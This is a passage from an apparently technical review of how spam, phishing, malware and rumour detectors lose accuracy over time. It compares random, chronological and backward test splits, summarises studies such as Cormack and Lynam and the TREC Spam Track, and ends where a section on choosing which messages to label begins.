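Pendlebury and colleagues attribute the high cross-validation scores to malware families, groups of closely related programs that play much the same role as campaigns do in spam. Cross-validation is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training set, whereas a detector in use has to classify programs from families that did not exist when it was trained. They expect a detector to do fairly well on apps older than its training data, because that data will often include a variant of an old family.

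Some of the fall probably comes from the smaller training set rather than from time. Cross-validation trained the detectors on nine tenths of three years of apps, while the time-ordered test trained them on 2014 alone. More training data would normally help, even without any leakage. The table therefore shows how far a published score may be from performance in use, but it doesn't separate the effect of families from that of training set size.

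The gap also nearly disappears when most apps are malicious. With 90% malware in both training and test data, DREBIN's F1 fell only from 0.98 to 0.94 and MaMaDroid's from 0.97 to 0.96. A program that called every app malware would score 0.95, so F1 can stay high even when a detector gets much worse at telling malicious apps from legitimate ones. A study that reports only F1 on a mailbox with that much spam could easily miss the effect of time.

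### Near-copies and shared events in rumour detection

Research on rumour detection comes closest to testing the worked example. Rumour detectors label social media posts as rumours or ordinary posts, and many posts repeat the same story. *It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) compared random and chronological splits on four collections of posts. Both splits used 70% of the posts for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, so the amount of training data was the same, unlike in the malware comparison.

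They also counted near-copies, which were test posts within an edit distance of 20 from a training post. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one post into another. Their counts for BERT, a pretrained language model, make it possible to recalculate accuracy without the near-copies in the test sets.

| Collection | Near-copies in random test set | Near-copies in later test set | Accuracy, random split (without near-copies) | Accuracy, chronological split (without near-copies) |
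| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter 15 | 35 of 149 | 3 of 148 | 92% (89%) | 57% (58%) |
| Twitter 16 | 26 of 83 | 6 of 82 | 94% (93%) | 59% (58%) |
| PHEME | 181 of 1,161 | 39 of 1,161 | 87% (86%) | 74% (74%) |
| Weibo | 129 of 933 | 41 of 933 | 93% (92%) | 89% (90%) |

Near-copies were much more common in the random test sets, and BERT labelled almost all of them correctly. But removing them lowered accuracy on the random splits by at most three percentage points, which left most of the gap between the random and chronological splits. On Twitter 15, for example, BERT labelled 89% of the remaining posts correctly in the random split and only 58% in the chronological one.

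The rest of the gap could come from posts that describe the same event in different words. PHEME can be used to check this because its posts belong to nine news events, such as the unrest in Ferguson. Mu and colleagues also trained on eight of the events and tested on the ninth, for each event in turn. This is equivalent to keeping each spam campaign entirely in either the training set or the test set. The table gives F1 as a percentage, averaged over rumours and non-rumours.

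| Detector | Random | Events kept whole | Chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 80.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 84.8 | 70.7 | 73.7 |
| BERTweet, pretrained on tweets | 85.0 | 71.4 | 71.6 |

Keeping all posts about an event on the same side of the split lowered each detector's score by about as much as ordering the posts by time. This suggests that, in this collection, nearly all of the random split's advantage comes from training on other posts about the same events, and that change over time explains little of it. There were only nine events and scores varied a lot between them, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

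These results suggest that deleting near-identical messages from a spam test set would not be enough. Campaigns often go out in several versions, and a spammer may rewrite the text completely while selling the same product through the same website. A tester who groups messages only by similar wording will split some of these campaigns between the training and test sets, and the score will still be too high. Links, phone numbers and attachments may be better ways to identify messages from the same campaign.

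The four collections aren't equally good evidence. In Twitter 16 and Weibo, the rumours and the ordinary posts came from periods that didn't overlap, so Mu and colleagues had to divide each class by date separately. A detector may have partly learned to tell those periods apart. Twitter 15 and PHEME don't have this problem, but Twitter 15's test set is small, at about 150 posts.

### Running time backwards

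Detectors might perform worse on later data because later messages are harder to classify. A backward split, which trains on the newest messages and tests on the oldest, can help check this. It doesn't reflect how a detector would be used, but it has the same amounts of training and test data as a forward split and the same separation between the two periods. If performance drops about as much in both directions, the separation in time is probably the cause, rather than later messages being harder.

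Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, ran forward, backward and random splits on five rumour collections. These are BERT's accuracies:

| Collection | Random | Forward | Backward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter 15 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Twitter 16 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Weibo 16 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
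| Weibo 20 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Sun-MM | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The Twitter 15 and 16 scores are lower here than in the earlier comparison because these tests used four labels instead of two, so random guessing scores only about 0.25.

The random split gave the highest accuracy on every collection. On Twitter 15, accuracy was the same whether detectors trained on earlier posts and were tested on later ones (forward) or the reverse (backward), which suggests that the separation in time lowered accuracy, whatever its direction. On Weibo 20, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points forward but only 2 backward. Mu and colleagues suggest that the detectors learn recurring rumours. If later posts contain old rumours as well as new ones, training on them prepares a detector for the earlier period better than the reverse. Weibo 16 showed the opposite pattern, so training on later posts doesn't always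 work better.

A backward split also changes the test messages, and the oldest fifth of a collection may just be easier to classify than the newest fifth. Mu and colleagues measured how much vocabulary the training and test posts shared, as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. On Twitter 15 this was 19.6% for the random split and between 11% and 12% for the forward and backward splits, which fits the fall in accuracy. On Weibo 20 it was 20.9% forward and 21.8% backward, much too small a difference to explain a gap of 16 points in accuracy, so something other than shared vocabulary must have made the newest posts harder.

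On Weibo 16, a detector that read only other users' comments, not the posts themselves, was 93% accurate on the random split and 94% on the forward split. Comments on false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "truth", which are useful whatever the rumour is about. The higher accuracy on random splits therefore seems to depend partly on features tied to particular stories. The evidence is mixed, though, since compared with the random split, the same detector lost 7 points on the forward split of Weibo 20 and 20 points on the backward split of Weibo 16.

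Adaptation by spammers is a reason to expect a detector to lose more performance when it is trained on earlier messages and tested on later ones than when the order is reversed. Only spammers writing after the training period can respond to the detector by avoiding words it has learned. But new products and new scams could produce the same asymmetry without any adaptation, so a larger loss on later messages would only be a hint that spammers had adapted.

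### Objections to time-ordered comparisons

A model might score lower on a time-ordered test because it had less training data or because the test had an unusual mix of topics. The amount of training data could have affected the malware comparison, but the rumour studies used equal amounts and still found large gaps. Søgaard and colleagues addressed both problems in their headline-writing experiment by testing three programs on the same articles from 2004, after training them on similar amounts of data. They scored each program by ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a headline shares with the one a journalist wrote. Copying the article's first sentence scored 0.110.

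| Training articles | ROUGE-2 |
| --- | --- |
| Random half of 1994–2003 | 0.205 |
| 1994–1998 | 0.161 |
| 1999–2003 | 0.208 |

Using the older articles removed almost half of the program's advantage over copying. The test articles never changed, so their difficulty can't explain the loss. The articles also came from a similar mix of publishers in each case.

A spam tester could run a similar comparison by choosing a test month, then training one detector on 10,000 earlier messages and another on 10,000 messages from the whole period, including other mail from the test month. Any difference in score would then come from what the detectors learned. To measure how much of that difference comes from shared campaigns, the tester could train a third detector on 10,000 messages from the whole period, after removing every campaign that appears in the test.

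Another objection is that a single chronological split gives only one result, which may be a fluke, while tenfold cross-validation at least gives ten scores to average. Repeating the training on the same split doesn't solve this. In the PHEME experiment, logistic regression's chronological F1 varied by only 0.1 points over five runs, because each run used the same posts and changed only the random seed. When the researchers held out different events, F1 varied by 6.3 points.

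A few senders can distort the result for spam as well. In one test by Martins da Cruz and Cormack, the detector wrongly blocked 60 ham messages, 26 of them from a handful of newsletters, including those of the New York Times and CNN. Without those newsletters, the false positive rate would have been more than 40% lower. Testers can check for this by repeating the test with cuts at several dates and reporting each score. The scores aren't independent, since neighbouring cuts share most of their messages, but they show whether the result depends on one unusual month.

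Søgaard and colleagues argue more generally that no way of dividing old data can replace a new sample. They tested programs on seven language tasks, none of them spam detection. They used random splits, splits that put the longest sentences in the test set, and "adversarial" splits that made the test set as different from the training set as possible. They compared the results with scores on new samples of the kind of text users would expect the programs to handle.

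Random splits generally gave scores that were too high. In one task, detecting whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped, the program removed 81% of a guessing baseline's errors on random splits, 71% on adversarial splits and only 45% on new samples. Scores on adversarial splits were closest to those on new samples on average. But like any split, adversarial splits can only rearrange the differences a collection already contains, and their scores were still too high in four of the seven tasks.

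Random splits can also favour the wrong program. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one component from a program that labels parts of speech, its score on random splits fell from 0.962 to 0.952, so the component seemed useful. On the new sample, the program scored 0.927 with the component and 0.930 without it. Random splits would still rank detectors correctly if they all lost the same amount on new data, but this result shows that the ranking can reverse.

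The criticism applies less strongly to time-ordered splits than to the others. In three of the seven tasks, the "new sample" was a later part of the same collection, such as the last year of news headlines or the last day of tweets. A time-ordered spam test provides a new sample in that sense. But the later messages still come from the same mailboxes as the training data, and the same people usually labelled both. A detector meant for other users also needs testing on mail from people whose messages were not in the training data.

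## How much frozen detectors lose on later spam

If spam keeps changing, a frozen detector should catch less of it over time. Cormack and Lynam looked for this decline in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, using 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, about 82% of them spam. They compared eleven variants of six free spam filters by running each over the messages in order of arrival. Most variants received the correct label for each message right after classifying it, so they kept learning throughout.

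### Fixed rules in one person's mailbox

One variant, SpamAssassin 2.63 with its learning component switched off, used only hand-written rules. Each rule that matches a message adds a fixed number of points, and the program marks the message as spam if the total exceeds 5.

Cormack and Lynam fitted a curve to the full eight months of results, and it estimates that the rules missed 7.73% of spam at the start and 11.37% at the end. The odds of missing a spam message grew by a factor of 1.53 over that period (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72). The rules blocked only 17 of 9,038 ham messages, and the rate of these errors did not change significantly over time.

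None of the learning filters got worse at catching spam:

| Filter | Spam missed at the start | Spam missed at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpamAssassin, rules only | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| SpamAssassin, learning component only | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| SpamProbe | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| CRM114 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| DSPAM | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Bogofilter | 8.0% | 5.5% |
| SpamBayes | 5.9% | 5.8% |

The learning filters started with no training data, so their gains from training could have hidden any increase in the spam's difficulty. Cormack and Lynam never trained a learning filter on the early months and then froze it, so the table can't show how a learned detector's performance would have changed over time without corrections.

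SpamAssassin's rule writers could also have seen spam from the autumn of 2003 and written rules to match it, because Cormack and Lynam chose the current version of each filter in February 2004, when about six of the eight months of mail had already arrived. Most of the test therefore breaks the order constraint, and only the mail from the last few weeks is certainly newer than the rules. Rules from before August 2003 would probably have missed more spam overall, but it's hard to say whether the rise from start to end would have been larger or smaller.

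Two bursts of unusual mail complicate the trend further. Errors jumped around the 6,000th message because of an e-mail virus, and again around the 17,000th because of backscatter. Backscatter is the error messages people receive when a spammer forges their address as the sender and mail servers reject the spam. Cormack and Lynam counted both viruses and backscatter as spam.

From a sample of the spam that the rules missed, they estimated that 24% was backscatter, 20% was viruses, and only 51% was ordinary advertising. These shares are rough. 24% of the 3,802 missed messages would be about 900, but a separate sample of all the incoming spam implies only about 400 backscatter messages in the whole mailbox. Still, a large part of the error clearly had little to do with advertisers rewording their messages.

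Both bursts fell in the first 35% of the mail and raised the error rate near the start of the fitted curve, so the rise would probably have been steeper without them. The confidence interval is also too narrow, because it treats messages as independent when messages from one campaign tend to get past the same rules. Cormack and Lynam attribute the rise to spammers adapting, although the error rates alone are not enough to establish the cause.

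They also recalculated the results of an earlier experiment with a learned filter called Filtron. Its developers had trained it on PU3, a public collection of one person's mail, and then tried it on seven months of real mail. Filtron missed more spam in the real mail than in PU3 (10.7% compared with 4.9%) but blocked less ham (1.0% compared with 2.8%). Raising the threshold for calling a message spam would have a similar effect, so Filtron may have been about as good as before at telling spam from ham. The ham also differed, because the makers of PU3 had discarded about 80% of the original ham, largely mail from regular correspondents.

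### Ten days of spam on Twitter

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Features Based Real-time Detection of Drifted Twitter Spam*, reported a much faster loss. They collected tweets containing links on ten consecutive days and kept 100,000 spam tweets and 100,000 others from each day. Their detectors used 12 numbers rather than the words of the tweet. These numbers were either supplied by Twitter or counted from the tweet, and included the account's age, its number of followers and earlier tweets, and the number of hashtags, links, characters and digits in the message.

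Chen and colleagues trained three types of classifier on 10,000 spam tweets and 10,000 other tweets from one half of day 1, then tested them on the other half and on each of the next nine days. A random forest and a single decision tree caught about 90% of the spam on day 1 but less than 40% on day 9. A Bayesian network caught 70% on day 1 and less than 50% on most later days.

The classifiers remained about as good at recognising legitimate tweets. The random forest and the decision tree labelled more than 90% of them correctly every day, and the Bayesian network nearly 90%. Users would have seen a lot more spam without a matching rise in legitimate tweets flagged as spam.

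The day-1 score comes from a random split, so campaigns and accounts that appeared in both halves probably inflated it and explain some of the fall after day 1. They can't explain all of it, because performance kept falling on later days. In another experiment, with 5,000 labelled training tweets, the random forest's F1 fell from about 0.80 on day 2 to 0.55 on day 9.

To check whether the spam itself had changed, Chen and colleagues compared the distribution of each feature on neighbouring days. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

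D(P‖Q) = the sum, over every value x, of P(x) × log[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the share of one day's tweets that have the value x, and Q(x) is the share on the next day. The divergence is zero if the two days match and grows as they differ more. For example, if half of one day's spam came from new accounts and 90% of the next day's did, the divergence would be 0.51 with natural logarithms. The researchers added half a count to every value to avoid dividing by zero when a value was missing from one day.

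The table gives the divergence for spam on some pairs of days, and the highest value for other tweets on any pair.

| Feature | Spam, days 1–2 | Spam, days 7–8 | Spam, days 8–9 | Spam, days 9–10 | Other tweets, highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account age | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Tweets sent by the account | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Links in the tweet | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
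| Digits in the tweet | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Spam changed more than other tweets on nearly every measure. This may be partly because spam came from fewer accounts. If a few hundred accounts sent most of a day's spam, losing some of them overnight would greatly shift the distribution of account ages, even if the remaining spammers did not change their behavior.

The last two rows suggest that day 9, when recall was below 40%, was unlike the days on either side of it. The numbers of links and digits in spam hardly changed for a week, then shifted sharply on day 9 and again on day 10. A single large campaign with its own format could explain this. The lowest score may be due more to one unusual day than to the detector steadily becoming outdated over eight days. Chen and colleagues averaged 100 runs with different training samples, but every run used the same ten days.

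Chen and colleagues relied on a single security firm, Trend Micro, for their labels, and counted a tweet as spam if the firm had recorded its link as malicious. Spam whose links were missing from those records counted as legitimate, so some apparent false positives may have been real spam. The firm's coverage could also have varied. If it found most of one campaign's links on day 9 but few of another's, measured recall would change even if the mix of spam on Twitter had not.

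### The same loss at a realistic share of spam

Half of the tweets in each day's test were spam, but Chen and colleagues put the real share on Twitter at about 5%. The table shows how a fall in recall from 0.9 to 0.4 would change a detector's results on 10,000 tweets at each of these spam rates, assuming that it wrongly flags 10% of legitimate tweets in every case.

| Share of spam | Recall | Spam flagged | Other tweets flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
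| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.9 | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 450 | 950 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 200 | 950 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

On the balanced data, four out of five flagged tweets are still spam after the loss. At the realistic base rate, only a third of flagged tweets are spam before the loss, and less than a fifth are afterwards. A detector like this would be unusable for blocking tweets automatically even on day 1, which the balanced test doesn't show.

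Accuracy, by contrast, understates the loss. When 5% of messages are spam, a detector that goes from missing 10% of spam to missing 60% loses only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

### A repair with 100 new labels

Chen and colleagues tried to recover the lost recall with a method that they call Lfun, short for learning from unlabelled tweets. It updates the detector in four steps:

1. Train a random forest on the old labelled tweets.
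2. Run it on new, unlabelled tweets. Add every tweet that it classifies as spam to the training set, labelled as spam, and retrain.
3. Find the new tweets that between 40% and 70% of the forest's trees classify as spam. The researchers had found that most mistakes fell in this range.
4. Pick 100 of those tweets at random, have a person label them, and train the forest again with these labels included.

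Step 2 takes no extra effort, but it mostly finds spam that resembles the old spam, so step 4 uses hand labels to add examples of the new kind.

On day 9, recall rose from about 40% to more than 90%. F1 stayed above 0.80 on every test day except day 8. These are large gains for 100 labels, but the accuracy figures suggest a tradeoff. When Chen and colleagues trained on day 1 and tested on day 5, accuracy was between 70% and 80%, depending on the number of old labelled tweets.

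Because the test data were balanced, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of legitimate tweets the detector labels correctly. If recall was 90%, an accuracy of 80% means the detector flagged 30% of legitimate tweets, and an accuracy of 70% means it flagged 50%. The original random forest flagged fewer than 10% in the ten-day test. F1 doesn't make this increase in false positives clear, since 90% recall with 30% false positives still gives an F1 of 0.82 on balanced data.

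At a 5% base rate, the same figures give a precision of 0.14, lower than the decayed detector's 0.17 in the table above. This is probably because step 2 adds new examples only as spam, which biases the forest towards predicting spam. Lowering the original detector's threshold might therefore have achieved some of the same gain. The researchers would have had to compare the original and repaired detectors at the same false positive rate to find out.

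### E-mail collections from different years

In *A review of spam email detection*, Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test on five public e-mail collections, which they dated between 2000 and 2010. They trained four filters on each collection. Each filter used either naive Bayes or a support vector machine (SVM), and represented messages by either plain word counts or TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that few messages contain. In tenfold cross-validation, accuracy was between 95.5% and 99.5%. The researchers then tested each filter on the other four collections.

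The review's abstract reports error rates of up to 48.81%. The highest rate comes from a naive Bayes filter trained on CSDMC, a collection from 2010, and tested on Ling-Spam, a collection from 2000, so the test collection is ten years older than the training collection. About 96% of the errors came from the filter blocking 56% of Ling-Spam's ham, which is taken from the mailing list for linguists. The result shows how badly a filter can handle linguists' mail when it was trained without any, but it provides almost no evidence about later spam.

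If time were the main problem, filters should do worse on newer collections than on older ones. Averaging the published results for the TF-IDF filters gives no sign of this:

| Filter | Average error on newer collections | Average error on older collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 21.5% | 20.1% |
| SVM | 24.8% | 35.2% |

The source of the mail seems to have mattered more than its date. The SVM trained on CSDMC was 98.6% accurate on the SpamAssassin collection, which is at least four years older. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues note that the two collections have similar sources. This accuracy is so close to the cross-validation accuracy that the collections may share some messages.

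Another of their experiments gives better evidence about time, because the spam came from one source. Bruce Guenter, who has published the spam he receives since 1998, provided test messages from 2010 and 2018. The table shows recall for each training collection, averaged over the four filters.

| Training collection | Recall on 2010 spam | Recall on 2018 spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ling-Spam (2000) | 66% | 59% |
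| SpamAssassin (2002–2006) | 65% | 68% |
| Enron-Spam (2006) | 90% | 86% |
| TREC 2007 | 79% | 90% |
| CSDMC (2010) | 86% | 75% |

Twelve of the 20 filters did worse on the 2018 spam and eight did better. The average across all 20 fell from 77% to 76%. So with the source held constant, eight years of change made little difference on average, although individual filters gained up to 16 percentage points or lost up to 20.

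These figures cover only spam, so a filter that flagged every message would score 100%. This matters most for the filters trained on TREC 2007, which improved the most. The SVM with TF-IDF caught 97% of the 2018 spam, but it had also blocked between 27% and 74% of the ham in the other four collections. Its high recall may only show that it flags most unfamiliar mail.

The researchers also tested only on messages in English, which made up 76% of Guenter's spam in 2010 and 18% in 2018, so the test left out the most obvious change in his spam over that period. Enron-Spam had a different advantage, because it contains some of Guenter's own spam from 2004 and 2005. The filters trained on CSDMC come closest to a normal test of a frozen detector, because their training mail dates from the same year as the first test. Their average recall fell by 11 points.

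### Phishing and scam tests from 2025 and 2026

SpamAssassin 2.63 and Twitter as it was in 2015 are outdated, and even the 2018 spam predates the language models that can now write fluent phishing messages. More recent work covers newer attacks, but few of the tests are temporally consistent.

The most detailed results by year come from Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*. Their detector first checks the links in an e-mail and passes unclear cases to DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that reads the text. They tested it on phishing e-mails and on spam-trap messages, which are sent to addresses set up only to attract spam. Both sets cover 2015 to 2025. The table shows averages of the yearly recall figures.

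| Test messages | 2015–2019 | 2020–2023 | 2024–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 98.1% | 95.0% | 91.1% |
| Spam trap | 94.4% | 95.2% | 93.9% |

Recall on phishing fell by seven percentage points, while recall on spam-trap messages barely changed. Berjawi and colleagues suggest that phishing recall fell because recent phishing uses more legitimate-looking domains and more text written with the help of language models, but they did not test either explanation.

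The training links include phishing addresses collected as late as September 2025, so for most of the test the detector had information from after the messages it was classifying. The result therefore doesn't measure how a detector from 2015 aged over ten years. If anything, those links should have helped most with the newest phishing, which makes the decline more interesting. The detector's text component was trained mainly on synthetic messages and mail that was at least 15 years old, and it may have become outdated.

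The legitimate messages in both tests came from Enron, so the detector never had to separate phishing from legitimate 2025 mail such as delivery notices and password resets. Even so, the overall precision and recall imply that it flagged 5% to 6% of the Enron messages, far more than most people would accept.

Studies of scam websites have the same difficulty with legitimate examples. *PP3D* (2025) describes a detector designed to recognise images of web pages that trick visitors into harmful actions. It caught 97.8% of the malicious images from campaigns collected well after its training data, at a false positive rate of 1%, or five mistakes on 500 harmless images. But those harmless images came from the original collection run, so only the malicious images were new.

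*Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) tested a phishing-page detector on 6,000 websites, half phishing sites active on 19 January 2026 and half harmless sites from a current popularity ranking. The training data were almost five years older, and performance fell by about 10%. That is a modest loss over such a long period, although well-known websites may be easier to recognise as harmless than the small business pages that people also visit.

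The closest match to the malware tests is a study outside messaging. *PhishingHook* (2025) covers phishing smart contracts, programs on the Ethereum blockchain that steal from people who use them. It trained three detectors on contracts from October 2023 to January 2024 and tested them on each of the next nine months, with harmless contracts from matching dates. The detectors' AUT scores for F1 were 0.89, 0.84 and 0.79, all fairly high, though these averages could hide a decline in the last months.

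A test message can have a later date but contain an old attack. *Filter-then-Verify* (2026) trained a detector of social engineering (attempts to manipulate people into giving away information or access) on Enron mail from 1999 and 2000, then tested it on mail from 2001 and 2002. The attacks were synthetic, and those in the later period were copied from the training period with their dates moved forward by 731 days. The detector caught 34 of 38. The paper concludes that the signs of such attacks do not change over time, but this test could not have shown a change because only the legitimate mail was new.

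Better data already exist. *PhreshPhish* (2025) provides a collection of phishing websites in which every test page is newer than every training page. It also leaves out test pages that closely resemble a training page. For e-mail, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) analyses 2.9 million phishing messages from June 2025 to June 2026. Testers could split these messages by month, but they would still need legitimate e-mail from the same period.

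Research on text messages is at a similar stage. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares the vocabulary of British messages from 2011 with that of American messages from 2024. Words such as "cash" and "draw" marked the older messages, and "IRS" (the American tax authority) marked the newer ones. That difference could come from the change of country as easily as from 13 years of change in spam, and the comparison involved no detector. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) uses 43,741 real messages with exact sending times, but leaves testing all its detectors on one time-ordered split for future work.

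### Comparing the rates of loss

On average, SpamAssassin's rules lost about half a percentage point a month, and the better Twitter classifiers lost about six points a day. This difference doesn't show that Twitter spam changed hundreds of times faster than e-mail spam, because the detectors and tests also differed. The Twitter classifiers relied mostly on facts about accounts, several of which change at once when a spammer loses one account and opens another. SpamAssassin's rules looked for patterns in messages, and their developers may already have seen much of the spam from the test period. The Twitter loss was also measured from a result on a random split to a result on what looks like an unusual day.

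Comparing detectors within one study is safer because they are tested on the same messages. On Twitter, the Bayesian network's recall had dropped by fewer percentage points than the random forest's by day 9, but it had started 20 points lower. A small drop doesn't make a detector better if its recall was poor from the start, so final recall matters as well as the size of the drop.

Jáñez-Martino and colleagues trained filters on CSDMC and tested them on eight years of e-mail spam. An SVM with plain word counts caught 93% of the 2010 spam and 90% of the 2018 spam, while naive Bayes with TF-IDF fell from 82% to 62%. Both were trained on the same messages and tested on the same later spam, so the difference in their losses came from how the filters were built.

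## Testing detectors that keep learning

A frozen detector is useful for measuring how spam changes, but few people run one for long. Martins da Cruz and Cormack note that most open-source filters keep training while in use, either on every message or only on those they misclassify. Their performance depends on the program, the supply of labels and the retraining schedule. A detector that does well when every message gets a correct label at once may do badly when labels take a week. A test of an updated detector therefore has to specify which messages get labels, how late the labels arrive and when the detector retrains.

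### The TREC procedure

The TREC Spam Track ran from 2005 to 2007 and tested detectors as they learned. Its organisers supplied free software, which Cormack describes in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (2006). The software reads a collection of messages and an index file with their order and correct labels, then repeats four steps:

1. It passes the next message to the detector.
2. The detector returns a label and a score.
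3. The software records both.
4. It gives the detector the correct label, and the detector can update itself before the next message.

The detector classified each message before training on it. The rules also banned network access, so the detector could not use blocklists from a later date.

Step 4 models an ideal user who checks each message immediately. Real users read mail in batches and don't report every error, so the organisers added other kinds of feedback. Cormack lists four in *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (2007):

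| Mode | Labels the detector receives | What it models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | Every label, right after each message | An ideal user |
| Delayed | Labels that come later, or never | A user who reads mail now and then and may not report errors |
| Partial | Labels for some recipients' mail only | A shared system where some users never report errors |
| Active | A limited number, for messages the detector selects | A user who will answer a few questions |

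The public collection for 2007 contains all 75,419 messages that one server received between 8 April and 6 July 2007, about two thirds of them spam, according to Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*. It was the track's first public collection in which all the ham and spam reached the same server in the same period, so it also meets the same-period constraint. The full results are in *The Sixteenth Text Retrieval Conference* (2008), published by NIST, the American standards institute that runs TREC.

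In the delayed mode, detectors received labels for the first 10,000 messages and none for the other 65,419. If mail arrived at a steady rate, the labels stopped after about 12 days and the detectors ran for another 11 weeks without them. This is close to a single time-ordered split, except that the detectors could adjust themselves using the unlabelled messages, and the published score includes the first 10,000 messages, when they were still learning from labels.

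### How errors differed between modes

TREC's main measure was the area above the ROC curve. An error of 0.01% means that ham scores higher than spam in one out of 10,000 random ham-spam pairs. The table shows results from *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* (Sculley and Wachman, 2007) for three versions of the paper's own detector and for SpamProbe, a free filter.

| Detector | Immediate | Delayed | Partial | Active |
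| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tftS1F | 0.0099% | 0.0214% | 0.0878% | 0.0413% |
| tftS2F | 0.0103% | 0.0225% | 0.0858% | 0.0144% |
| tftS3F | 0.0093% | 0.0226% | 0.0919% | 0.0476% |
| SpamProbe | 0.0617% | 0.1373% | 0.4870% | Not run |

The error roughly doubled in the delayed mode. For wat3 from the University of Waterloo, the leading detector in both modes, it rose from 0.0055% to 0.0086%. Sculley and Wachman took the increase in their own detector's error as a sign of concept drift. Drift probably explains some of the increase, but the immediate mode also supplied more than seven times as many labels, which would help even if spam never changed.

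NIST reports that the learning curves show no substantial decline as the period without labels went on. But each point on these cumulative curves averages over all the mail up to then, so a bad final week would barely lower the curve.

Some detectors depended much more on a steady supply of labels. One entry from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, sjtMulti2, had an error of 0.07% in the immediate mode and 17% in the delayed mode. The increase in error also varied between mailboxes. On a private collection of one person's mail, the best detector's error rose more than thirteenfold, from 0.0042% to 0.0568%, when only the first 20,000 of 161,975 messages were labelled. That test covered about seven months instead of three. Since 95% of the mail was spam, the labelled part probably included only about 1,000 ham messages.

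Small differences between the leading detectors mean little. Sculley and Wachman traced a jump in error to one message, a German stock tip in capital letters that TREC had labelled as ham. The collection has 25,220 ham messages, so one that scores above all the spam adds 0.004 percentage points to the error. That is more than the gap between wat3 and the best of Sculley and Wachman's detectors in the immediate mode.

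The partial mode was harder than the delayed mode, although it supplied three times as many labels. All 30,388 labels were for one recipient's mail. Sculley and Wachman's detectors had errors of 0.01% to 0.02% on that person's mail and 1.8% to 1.9% on everybody else's. Many of the other accounts were disused or existed only to attract spam, so their ham may have been unusual.

This result undermines an argument Cormack made in 2006, when he decided against a test that permanently withheld some labels. He reasoned that missing labels would have the same effect as a smaller training collection. That would be true if the labels were missing at random, but users who report errors may receive different mail from users who don't.

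### Labels that arrive late

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes immediate labels, delayed labels and labels that never arrive, which it calls infinite latency. In these terms, TREC's 2007 delayed mode switched from immediate labels to infinite latency. The 2006 version used delayed labels, all of which eventually arrived after random waits that averaged between 500 and 1,000 messages, or several days of mail.

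In *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007), Cormack gives errors for both kinds of feedback on four collections. These are the results for OSBF-Lua, arguably the best detector that year, and for an entry from Humboldt University in Berlin:

| Collection | OSBF-Lua, immediate | OSBF-Lua, delayed | Humboldt, immediate | Humboldt, delayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public, English | 0.054% | 0.167% | 0.156% | 0.196% |
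| Public, Chinese | 0.004% | 0.067% | 0.035% | 0.050% |
| Private, MrX2 | 0.036% | 0.065% | 0.210% | 0.229% |
| Private, SB2 | 0.130% | 0.369% | 0.623% | 0.810% |

Delaying the labels increased OSBF-Lua's error much more than Humboldt's, whose team had trained its detector extensively beforehand. An untrained detector has to classify hundreds of messages before its first label arrives, and the score counts all those mistakes. Part of the increase that seemed to come from delay therefore probably came from starting untrained, a problem an established mail service wouldn't have. Delay still raised Humboldt's error by 9% to 40%.

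More recent work on late labels mostly uses data other than spam. The malware experiment by Miller and colleagues, in which a one-week delay lowered detection by eight percentage points, is still one of the more realistic tests. *DT-GOL* (Wang and You, 2026) used 14 general data sets and delayed every label by a fixed number of examples. If the delay is 500 examples and the data change suddenly at example 5,000, the detector receives no label from the new period until example 5,500. Wang and You call this stretch the "blind adaptation zone".

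Detectors can try to adapt during this time by guessing the missing labels, but guessing can make them perform worse. In Wang and You's tests, one method designed for late labels ranked below an ordinary method that waited for them. *ADAPT* (2025), which uses a malware detector's own guesses as temporary labels, also warns that a naive version of this approach can lower performance.

A fixed delay is still much simpler than the delays in e-mail, where one user may report a message within a minute while another never opens it. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026), a theoretical study of labels that arrive late or not at all, points out that the time already spent waiting for a label is informative. For example, a customer who hasn't bought anything by day 7 is less likely to buy at all. Similarly, a message that has drawn no complaints after a week is more likely to be ham, but only if somebody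 has read it.

### Choosing which messages to label

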